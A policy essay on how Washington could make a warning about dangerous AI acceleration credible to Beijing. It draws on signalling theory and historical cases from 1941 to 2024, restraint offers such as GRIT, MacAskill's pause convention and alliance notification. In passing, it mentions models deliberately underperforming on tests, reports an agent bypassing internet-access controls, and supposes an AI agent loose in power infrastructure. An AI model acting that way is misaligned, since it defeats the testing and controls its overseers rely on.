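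## How to make a warning believable to a suspicious government

Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the day 0 message. A US government that had found a dangerous acceleration would send it in the hope that Chinese developers would slow down, but so might one that had found nothing and only wanted a longer lead.

### What a costly act adds

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 10% chance that the US government has found a dangerous acceleration. They expect it to send a warning 80% of the time if it has found one, and to bluff 40% of the time if it hasn't. Out of 100 such situations, the 10 real ones would lead to 8 true warnings and the other 90 would lead to 36 bluffs. Only 8 of the 44 warnings would be true, so a warning should raise the analysts' estimate from 10% to about 18%.

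If the warning comes with an expensive act that 80% of honest governments would take but only 5% of bluffers would, the 90 false situations now lead to 4.5 bluffs, and belief should rise to 64%. Expense doesn't help by itself. If only 20% of honest governments would pay for the act, belief would reach just 31%. The analysts' initial belief also matters a great deal, as trust does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Analysts who began at 1% would reach only 14%, even if 80% of honest governments would take the act.

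Political scientists call this kind of act a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Slantchev argues that real military moves do both. Letting outside evaluators into an AI company also does both, because it exposes secrets immediately and makes it embarrassing to throw the evaluators out later. A government that was bluffing would also have to worry about what the evaluators found.

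In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argued that a state can reassure a mistrustful one by taking risks for the sake of cooperation, but only if trustworthy states are more willing to take those risks than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support, though players in a laboratory have much less to lose than a government. Kydd's condition is a problem for Washington, which might sincerely fear AI acceleration and still refuse to risk any of its lead. Beijing would then be wrong to treat the refusal as proof of a bluff.

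Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes experiments in which most kinds of cost made a signal more credible only when they were high, but costs that the sender could later reduce worked even when they were low. Spending on defence against AI attacks is roughly of this kind, because it is useful if the danger is real and wasted if it isn't. Chinese analysts could therefore judge the warning partly by whether Washington was protecting American hospitals and power grids against the danger it described.

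Beijing also doesn't have to be sure the warning is true before it acts. A precaution that would work is worth taking if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the warning is true, is greater than what China would give up by taking it. At an 18% chance, ordering Chinese developers to test their own models for the same trend would easily be worthwhile, but ordering them to stop work probably wouldn't.

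### The warnings to Stalin in 1941

In early 1941 Germany and the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact, Britain was at war with Germany, and the United States was neutral. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Acting Secretary of State*, Welles (1941) recalled telling the Soviet ambassador in January that Washington had reports, which it believed "entirely authentic", of a German attack planned for early summer. On 20 March the ambassador asked for confirmation. Welles answered that he had more information confirming the report, but his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (1941) does not record him giving any details.

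Churchill gave Stalin a specific fact in a telegram of 3 April 1941, meant for personal delivery. Germany had been moving armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland, and had stopped because of a revolt in Serbia, according to the summary in the Churchill Archives Centre catalogue (1941). The British knew this because they had broken the German Enigma cipher. Churchill could not reveal that, so he attributed the information to a trusted agent, and Stalin could not judge how good the source was.

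The German troop movements could also have been meant to frighten Stalin into concessions. *The Chargé in Germany (Morris) to the Secretary of State*, sent from the American embassy in Berlin, reported that German officials might have planted the rumours of an attack. In *Sovjets Nemesis*, a Swedish translation of a chapter from his war memoirs, Churchill admits that in late May British intelligence chiefs were themselves expecting a new German–Soviet agreement. He also says that the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, held back Churchill's telegram to Stalin for more than two weeks because Cripps had just sent a longer warning of his own.

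Stalin also had reason to suspect Churchill's motives. A second telegram, which the Churchill Archives Centre dates to 5 April, suggested that Stalin begin defensive preparations and look for allies, at a time when Britain badly needed allies itself. War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake*, a popular account, attributes his scepticism to Britain's obvious interest in a quarrel between Germany and the Soviet Union. This can't be the whole explanation, because Stalin also rejected warnings from his own spies. On 17 June he scrawled an obscenity on a report from an agent in the German air ministry. The *Analytical List of Documents* in a collection of German diplomatic papers includes reports that Stalin wanted to avert war, and orders to German diplomats to combat rumours of war. He had staked a great deal on the pact, and believing the warnings would have meant accepting that it had failed.

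Germany invaded on 22 June. In early July, Welles told the same ambassador that Japan had decided to attack the Soviet Union as well. Welles had earned a hearing by being right about Germany, and this time the ambassador seemed very upset and called the news "very serious indeed". He asked whether the information was accurate, and Welles would vouch only for the reliability of the sources. Within days Welles was saying that Japan was still bargaining with Germany. The report turned out to be wrong, and Japan did not attack the Soviet Union that year.

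### Burns in Moscow, November 2021

President Biden sent CIA director William Burns, a former ambassador to Russia, to tell Vladimir Putin that the United States knew he was planning to invade Ukraine. Burns warned of serious consequences and set out the plans "in an unusual amount of detail", as Russia Matters' *CIA Chief* (2022) quotes him. In public the Kremlin said only that the two had discussed regional conflicts and the crisis in relations, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin, CIA Chief Discuss 'Regional Conflicts'* (2021).

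Putin did not deny the plans. Burns (2023) writes in *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* that he found Putin and his advisers "unmoved by the clarity of our understanding". Putin already knew his plans, so all he could learn from the evidence was that Washington knew them too. Burns thought Putin saw his chance to control Ukraine slipping away. He also thought Putin expected Ukraine to fold quickly, the Russian army to win with few losses, European leaders to be distracted and the Russian economy to withstand sanctions. Detailed intelligence about the plans would not have changed any of those expectations.

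Burns has given slightly different accounts of his report to Biden. In 2022 he remembered saying that Putin had not yet made an irreversible decision. In Russia Matters' *William Burns at George W. Bush Presidential Center*, he recalls telling Biden he was convinced the Russians would invade. Perhaps no evidence could have stopped the invasion by then.

An American official could make the mistake of using an acceleration notice to prove something that Beijing already accepts. If Chinese officials believe that the pace of AI development has doubled but doubt that this is dangerous, more proof of the pace would expose secrets without persuading them. Evidence of what the model's agents did in tests would be more useful.

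Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. As Washington published more intelligence on the invasion that winter, critics compared the US government to the boy who cried wolf, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*. Russia's invasion proved them wrong. If AI acceleration caused no visible harm for several years, even accurate notices would look like false alarms.

### Iran and Russia in early 2024

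On 3 January 2024, bombs killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, a general whom the United States had killed in 2020. Washington had privately warned Iran that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was preparing an attack, according to Associated Press' *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024). Under its "duty to warn" policy, the United States warns other governments of lethal threats, even those with which it has no diplomatic relations. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) dates the warning to more than a week before the bombing.

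The Jerusalem Post claims that the information in Washington's warning should have been enough to prevent the attack or limit the deaths. But the text of the warning is not public, so it is hard to say whether Iran disbelieved it, mishandled it or could not find the attackers in time. Iran then retaliated against targets unconnected with the group responsible, according to Terrorism Monitor's *Iran Attacks Non-ISKP Targets in Retaliation for Kerman Bombing*. Washington's accurate warning gave it little influence over Iran's response.

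In March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, because extremists had imminent plans to attack. Washington also warned the Russian government in private. Putin called the American statements "blatant blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilise" Russian society, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024). On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City concert hall. The Afghan branch of Islamic State claimed the attack, but Russian officials insisted that Ukraine and the West had organised it, as the Carnegie Endowment noted.

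Russia's security services may have taken the threat seriously despite Putin's public scorn. On the day of the embassy's warning, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had broken up a cell of the same group that was planning to attack Moscow synagogues, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *FSB says it prevented 100 Ukrainian terror attacks in past 2 years* (2024). After the massacre, the FSB's director acknowledged receiving American information but described it as general, although American officials told reporters that they had named the concert hall as a possible target.

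A government will sometimes use a warning from a rival it distrusts. In December 2017 Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped the FSB stop an attack in St Petersburg. The FSB could use that information to find suspects and check the claim. By 2024 relations were far worse. The American warning of an attack in Moscow that year was also public, so Putin would have seemed to be taking advice from Washington if he had acted on it. A private notice of AI acceleration would spare Chinese leaders that embarrassment.

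### Why each side would suspect the other

In March 2023, President Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. China's account of the first official talks on AI between the two governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, included a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Many Chinese officials see export controls on chips as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, and a request to slow down would fit that belief.

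The distrust extends to technical safeguards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden features to track them or shut them down, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied it. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded with a commentary headed "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" At the Paris AI summit that February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, had complained that relations were worsening just as the science was advancing, and that the big AI companies' lack of transparency made people nervous.

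American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning. They say they gave Beijing intelligence on Russia's plans before the invasion of Ukraine, and that Beijing passed it to Moscow. Some also distrust warnings from American companies. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That October, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it. If a Chinese ministry told such officials that a laboratory in Hangzhou was advancing dangerously fast and that both countries should slow down, they would ask the same questions Beijing would ask on day 0.

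Vance's and Sacks's remarks could make an American warning more believable. Chinese analysts might reasonably think that an administration that had mocked warnings about AI would bluff only 10% of the time. In the worked example, words alone would then raise their belief from 10% to 47%. But they might instead conclude that Washington was making safety arguments only because they had become useful.

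### Evidence that Beijing could check

Washington could offer several kinds of evidence for a warning of AI acceleration.

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would give away | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests that China runs on its own models | Models of a given ability can do research work, or misbehave in a given way | The test tasks, which developers could train for | Available |
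| Joint testing of an American model | That model has the ability it is said to have | The model's behaviour and some testing methods | Methods exist, but no public US–China programme |
| Outside evaluators inside the developer | How fast the company's research is moving, and perhaps why | Possibly the cause of the speed-up | METR did this at Anthropic |
| Monitoring of compute | How much capacity a developer has and how it uses it | Sites, capacity and information about customers | Estimates from outside are feasible; secure monitoring of workloads is immature |
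| Cryptographic commitment | A document existed on a given date and has not changed since | Nothing until the sender opens it | Available |

Tests that China can run itself require the least trust. Chinese researchers could run a public test such as PostTrainBench on their own models and compare the scores. But a developer six months behind may not yet have a model that shows the worrying behaviour. Washington could predict what Chinese developers will see when their models reach a certain score, and Beijing could check the prediction when they get there. That would show that Washington is reliable, but possibly too late for the decision on day 0.

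Joint testing would be faster, and it suits a warning better than a treaty. Under a treaty that limits AI, the worry is that a developer will hide what its model can do, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test. With a warning, Beijing would worry that the Americans were exaggerating, and faking a capability is much harder than hiding one. Chinese testers could bring new problems, so that the developer could not have trained on the answers, and set time limits too short for hidden human help.

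Chinese officials are unlikely to accept CAISI, the US testing body, as a neutral referee. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models weaker and less secure than American ones, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance. Joint tests would also need special access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which neither company offers in China.

Evidence for the doubled pace itself has to come from inside the developer, as METR's did. But METR is American, and because of Anthropic's redactions, Beijing would have to trust both of them. A team from a country that both governments trust, perhaps Singapore, could see the records and answer a few questions agreed in advance without revealing the method. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, so a new team could not help much on day 0 unless it was already in place.

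Compute monitoring would do little to prove this kind of warning, because counting Anthropic's chips would not have revealed its speed-up. Monitoring would also face the same suspicion that Nvidia's chips faced in 2025. It is more useful for checking whether a developer has kept a promise to slow down.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. An official adds a long random number to a document and puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code. Washington sends Beijing the code on day 0 and keeps the document. When Washington later hands over the document and the random number, Chinese analysts can check that the formula gives the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different document that produces it. The random number keeps the contents secret until then. Without it, if Washington committed to a bare percentage, Beijing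 could work out the code for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which matched.

A commitment proves when Washington wrote something down, but not that it was true. Washington could commit to ten contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true. Beijing should therefore ask for a numbered series of commitments and a date by which Washington will open them all.

Commitments could also make an audit less intrusive. If Anthropic had committed separately to each of the 15,000 or so task records behind its index of Claude's work, Chinese auditors could choose 60 at random and see only those. If 5% of the records did not support the company's claim, the auditors would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. A company could still fool auditors by inventing a consistent set of records, so someone the auditors trusted would need to watch the company create them.

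## Offering restraint along with the warning

When Washington sends Beijing its evidence on day 0, it could also make a reciprocity offer, in which a government takes or promises a step of restraint and asks for a matching one. For example, it could temporarily hold back the American developer and ask Beijing to hold back a Chinese one. This would partly answer the suspicion that the Americans want only China to slow down, but the United States would lose part of its lead if Beijing did not reciprocate.

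### Osgood's method

The psychologist Charles Osgood described how to make these offers in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. He thought the Cold War rivals were stuck because each was waiting for the other to concede first.

Under GRIT, a government publicly announces that it means to reduce tension and describes the step it is about to take. It then takes the step and invites the rival to respond in some form. According to the rules quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), it should keep taking such steps for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond or causes trouble elsewhere. It takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. The steps should vary, with scientific or economic gestures as well as military ones.

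*Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) adds that each step should be large enough for the rival to notice and small enough not to endanger the sender. Osgood advised against demanding anything specific in return, because a tense rival would probably think the demand excessive. If the rival does something hostile, the sender should respond firmly enough not to look weak, but leave room for further progress.

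The sender keeps its means of defence throughout. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that when Osgood restated his rules in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting a sender whose rival cheats. She also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival who cooperates on small steps may still cheat on large ones, where it has more to gain by cheating. For example, Beijing might match an American offer to publish test results, but that would be weak evidence that it would match a pause.

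### Kennedy's test pledge in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would "not be the first to resume." In the same speech he announced that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and Macmillan, the British prime minister, had agreed to talks in Moscow on a test ban. Kennedy's staff had consulted the Soviet government informally before the speech, according to Bunn.

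Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and Khrushchev later called it the greatest by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Five days after the speech, he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within two months they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Over the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material. Neither side verified the other's cuts, but they sounded each other out before each announcement.

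Kennedy gave up fairly little, because he could go on testing underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the thaw stalled that autumn partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. Khrushchev had also begun making his own offers, and Washington risked losing control of the process if it kept reciprocating.

It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Harvard's Belfer Center says Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in his White House files. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, did not hear of GRIT until decades later and said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. So the episode supports Osgood's idea but does not test it as a deliberate policy.

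### The nuclear cuts of 1991

After hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Negotiations might have taken years, so President George H.W. Bush decided to cut American weapons first and invite Gorbachev to do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. A very small group of officials prepared the plan in three weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*.

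On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018), letters from Bush reached selected heads of government and NATO's secretary-general that morning. Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. All of them learned of the plan only hours before the public did. Bush asked for their reactions, and in his address he thanked the three allied leaders for "valuable counsel", but there was no time for detailed consultation.

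Gorbachev was cautious on the telephone, though he let Bush say publicly that he was optimistic about the Soviet response. Eight days later an American team landed in Moscow to argue for a positive answer. Soon after the team arrived, the Soviet foreign ministry gave the team's leader the text of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening. In it, Gorbachev promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert and suspended nuclear testing for a year.

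Both leaders included some concessions that changed little. Gorbachev took bombers off alert, though they had not routinely been on it, and Bush cancelled three missile programmes that the Senate had already voted not to fund. The cuts were still very large. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

Nobody outside Russia knows how fully Moscow kept its promises. Its reports on the cuts became less and less informative and then stopped, and Russian officials later denied that the promises still bound them. The American officials Koch interviewed nevertheless considered the initiative a success, because they had been willing to make nearly all of their own cuts even if the Soviets did not match them.

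### Gorbachev's unmatched moratorium, 1985–87

Gorbachev had tried something similar six years earlier and failed. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The Reagan administration refused. A State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

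Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's advice. He announced the moratorium, began it, invited the United States to join, and extended it several times even though the United States did not. American scientists ran monitoring equipment at the main Soviet test site until their hosts told them to switch it off shortly before testing resumed, as NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported.

By late 1986 Soviet officials wanted to end their unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing. In a secret memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the Americans had conducted 23 tests during the moratorium and that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. They still valued the good publicity, so they proposed to resume testing only after the first American test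 of 1987, and to announce this on a Thursday because Western media gave the fullest coverage at the end of the week.

The United States held a nuclear test in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union ended its moratorium with a test later that month. A Soviet general told reporters that the moratorium had come close to upsetting military parity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban*. In September the two governments agreed to begin full-scale talks on nuclear testing by 1 December. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that the Soviet Union had by then conducted 16 tests since abandoning the moratorium, so it is hard to credit the talks to Soviet restraint.

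### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union appeared to match this by dropping its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971 and signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme instead. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, dates the Central Committee's approval of this huge expansion to the end of 1971. The programme violated the convention from 1975, when it took effect. Britain's draft of the treaty had provided for on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed this when they negotiated the final text.

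American deception may have made things worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) summarises a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to that history, American intelligence operatives spread false stories after 1969 that convinced Soviet leaders the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. If they are right, one part of the American government undermined an offer that another part had made sincerely. Before a president sent Beijing an offer on day 0, someone would need to check that no American agency was feeding China false information about American AI.

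### Why some offers were matched

Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1991 already had their own reasons to do what the Americans wanted. Khrushchev had agreed to talks on a test ban. Gorbachev had nuclear weapons scattered across republics that were trying to leave the Soviet Union, and those republics would give them up more readily if Moscow promised to destroy them. By contrast, Reagan wanted to continue testing, and the Soviet officials who ran the biological programme wanted to keep it. Four cases cannot prove a rule, and motives are easy to find once the outcome is known, but these cases suggest that Washington should begin by asking for something Beijing might want to do anyway.

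Being able to observe the other side's restraint also mattered, though less than one might expect. Each side could detect the other's nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which made Kennedy's offer easier to accept. The Americans could not see inside Soviet biological laboratories, and an AI company's research is about as hard to observe. But the United States had good evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1985, and kept testing anyway.

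The senders also differed in how much they valued what they gave up. Bush and Nixon gave up weapons they no longer much wanted, so they could accept a poor response. The Soviet generals wanted to go on testing, and they lost patience after less than a year and a half. An American government would care more about a six-month lead in AI than Bush cared about nuclear artillery, so it would be in much the same position as the Soviet generals, with less time to wait.

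### MacAskill's convention

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, posted on 4 February, MacAskill (2026) proposes a four-step plan in which the United States would commit in advance to a pause.

1. Governments define a threshold that marks the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic indicators serve as guidelines, and a panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed the threshold.
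2. The United States promises in advance to pause development of the most advanced AI for one month when the panel says so.
3. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights.
4. The delegates draft treaties on subjects that have little regulation, including limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

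The panel has to choose when to declare that the threshold has been crossed. MacAskill wants this to happen before AI poses a serious risk of taking control, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leader, but late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion is close and AI can help the delegates think.

One objection is that a leading country has little reason to stop. He replies that a pause would make theft and attack by others less likely, and that the country's leaders may feel uneasy about an upheaval that could unseat them. Another is that rivals could use the month to steal the leader's models, but he expects most of them to gain more from a seat at the convention. A third is that the leader could later ignore the treaties. He answers that it might choose to keep them, and that the delegates could build in guarantees, such as making further development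 an international project. He concedes that the plan works only if an intelligence explosion takes months or a few years, and that a one-month pause might be too long for a country only a few months ahead.

The reply about seats is the least convincing. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say at the convention, so Beijing would be giving up a month of work for limited influence over rules that Americans write. He compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, but there China had a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. A firm promise of comparable influence over the treaties would make Beijing more likely to attend.

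The timetable is also a problem. At double speed, a developer would make about five months of ordinary progress in the eleven weeks METR needed for its assessment at Anthropic, so the panel could not wait for another one. Verifying a Chinese pause within the month would also be hard unless both governments had already agreed on monitoring.

### What a one-month pause would cost

In the invented case, whether a one-month pause is acceptable depends on who else pauses and whether the Chinese developer has also learned to double its pace. The table shows how long the Chinese developer, working at its current speed, would then need to reach the American developer's position.

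| What happens during the month | Chinese developer at its old pace | Chinese developer at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 6 months | 3 months |
| Neither pauses | 7 months | 3 months |
| Both pause | 6 months | 3 months |
| Only the American developer pauses | 5 months | 2 months |
| Only the Chinese developer pauses | 8 months | 4 months |

If the Americans pause and the Chinese developer keeps its old pace, the American lead falls from six months to five, when without the pause it would have grown to seven. Even if the Chinese developer matches the pause, the Americans give up the month they would have gained. This is a real sacrifice, but the United States would still be clearly ahead.

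If the Chinese developer has also doubled its pace, the lead is only three months, and an unmatched one-month pause uses up a third of it. MacAskill suggests that the convention could extend the pause if delegates needed more time. An unmatched pause would eliminate the lead after three months if the Chinese developer has doubled its pace, and after six if it hasn't.

Under GRIT, it would be better to start with a shorter pause. A one-week pause would sacrifice about a quarter as much, and Washington could extend it if Beijing responded. But a pause short enough to be safe might go unnoticed, because Beijing would have difficulty telling it from an ordinary gap between training runs. American officials could get around this by inviting observers before the pause began. The models of stopping first also support this, because in them going first makes more sense when the rival can see it quickly.

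### Restraint in 2026

Companies have so far shown more restraint than governments, though mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got around controls on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI meant the pauses to give it time to improve its safeguards. It did not make them conditional on what competitors did or present them as an offer to anyone.

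Anthropic once promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This condition makes commercial sense, but it weakens the promise most when the race is close, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

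On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. This was a small success for Osgood's method, but the step OpenAI matched does not slow anything down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November goes further.

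The global step needs governments, and President Trump has shown little interest in slowing down. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On the day of the vow, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not set a pace for AI development. Trump could change his mind, and Bush's officials prepared the 1991 cuts in three weeks. But he would need to explain the change to Beijing as well as to his own supporters.

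China's stated position allows for cooperation on safety but includes no promise to slow down. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports international work on AI risks and wider access to the technology. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials working towards that target would find it hard to accept a request for a general pause.

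Beijing would be more likely to accept a narrower request. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. On day 0 people still supervise the American developer's automated research, so Washington could promise to continue this supervision for six months and invite Beijing to require the same of Chinese developers. The requirement would be a small burden on a Chinese developer while it was behind, and Beijing could present it as its own policy. Washington could extend the promise if Beijing agreed, and let it expire if Beijing refused or if evidence emerged that a Chinese laboratory had removed its human supervisors.

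## Whether allies should be told first

An American promise to keep people in charge of automated research would affect allied countries too, because the companies bound by it sell to allied banks and hospitals, buy chips from allied factories and rent data centres in allied countries. Allied governments would expect to be told about the day 0 finding, most of them before Beijing. Washington could tell allies first, tell them and Beijing at the same time, or tell Beijing first. Which order is best depends on how fast events are moving.

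### The arguments for each order

The best reason to tell allies first is that only they can take some of the useful actions. If Beijing hears first, Chinese firms can order Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment before officials in The Hague and Tokyo have time to respond. Chinese firms bought many Dutch machines in 2023, in the months before new export controls took effect.

Allies can also improve the message. The notice will calm or frighten Chinese leaders depending on what they already believe, and British or Japanese intelligence may know more about those beliefs than Washington does. Beijing will probably also ask allied governments about the notice. If a Chinese diplomat in London finds that the British have never heard of the American finding, the notice will look like a bluff. An ally that learns of the notice from Beijing or a newspaper will also be slower to believe the next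 American briefing. The case for telling allies first depends on a delay of days or weeks doing little harm, and on the finding staying secret that long.

If Beijing discovered that Washington had spent two weeks briefing ten governments before telling China, Chinese officials would conclude that the allies had agreed on a plan against them, and would treat any request for restraint as a demand. Telling everyone on the same day avoids this and leaves less time for leaks. President George H. W. Bush did this with his nuclear cuts in 1991. Same-day notice suits fast events, but it assumes that allies can wait to agree on a response until Beijing has been told.

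Telling Beijing first clearly makes sense if an American AI agent is loose in Chinese power stations, because only the Chinese can disconnect them. A warning about a trend rarely requires a response within hours. The stronger argument for going to Beijing first is that allies might block or leak an offer of restraint before Beijing has had a chance to answer. Kennedy's staff sounded out Moscow before his 1963 speech, and West German objections later helped to stall the thaw. Telling the rival first assumes that there is either an emergency or a bargain too fragile for allies to know about, and that the alliance will survive when they find out.

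### October 1962, hour by hour

By 20 October 1962 President Kennedy had decided to blockade Cuba after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites there. He then told allies and Moscow in quick succession.

| Washington time | Event | Hours before the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October, about midday | Kennedy tells the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore | 31 |
| 21 October, about 5 p.m. | Kennedy's message reaches Prime Minister Macmillan in London | 26 |
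| 22 October, about noon | Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, sees President de Gaulle in Paris | 7 |
| 22 October, about 5 p.m. | An American envoy briefs Prime Minister Diefenbaker in Ottawa | 2 |
| 22 October, 6 p.m. | Secretary of State Rusk gives the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, the text of the speech and a letter to Khrushchev | 1 |
| 22 October, 7 p.m. | Kennedy speaks on television and radio | 0 |

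The Organization of American States voted its support the next day, and the blockade began at 10 a.m. on 24 October.

Acheson recalled that de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform. When Acheson said he had come to inform, de Gaulle replied that he favoured independent decisions, and promised French support before looking closely at the photographs. Macmillan had more notice and used it to raise his fear that Khrushchev would retaliate against Berlin, but he too learned of the decision only after Kennedy had made it.

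Late notice worked with de Gaulle because Kennedy needed only his approval. It worked badly with Canada, whose air defences shared a joint command with America's. Diefenbaker resented having two hours' warning and held back the formal alert of Canadian forces until 24 October. After an AI warning, Washington would need allies to act, for instance by refusing export licences, so in this respect their position would be closer to Canada's than France's. Their evidence would also be a statistical estimate with a wide range, which is much easier to doubt than a photograph of a missile site.

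The Cuban missile crisis ended with a secret American assurance to the Soviet Union that most of NATO did not know about. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles in Turkey would leave within months if Moscow kept the assurance private. This probably helped persuade Khrushchev to back down. But Washington had bargained over Turkey's defences without asking Turkey, and the American officials who knew had to hide the assurance from allies for years. An American offer of restraint on AI would be harder to hide, since several companies would have to carry it out.

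### AUKUS and the warnings about Ukraine

France had a contract to build 12 conventional submarines for Australia when, on 15 September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced that Australia would have nuclear-powered ones instead. The three had negotiated the pact, known as AUKUS, in secret for months. About two weeks before the announcement, Australian ministers signed a joint statement with French officials that stressed the importance of the French programme. French officials got firm word of the pact only hours before it was announced. France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra, and President Biden conceded in late October that the handling had been clumsy.

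Within days of that concession, Biden was asking France to believe American intelligence. At the G20 summit in Rome, he shared evidence with the British, French and German leaders that Russia might invade Ukraine, and in November his director of national intelligence briefed NATO ambassadors. Britain believed the warning. The French and German services saw the same troops but doubted that Putin would use them. General Burkhard, the French chief of staff, later said his analysts had thought an invasion would cost Russia too much. The head of German foreign intelligence was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

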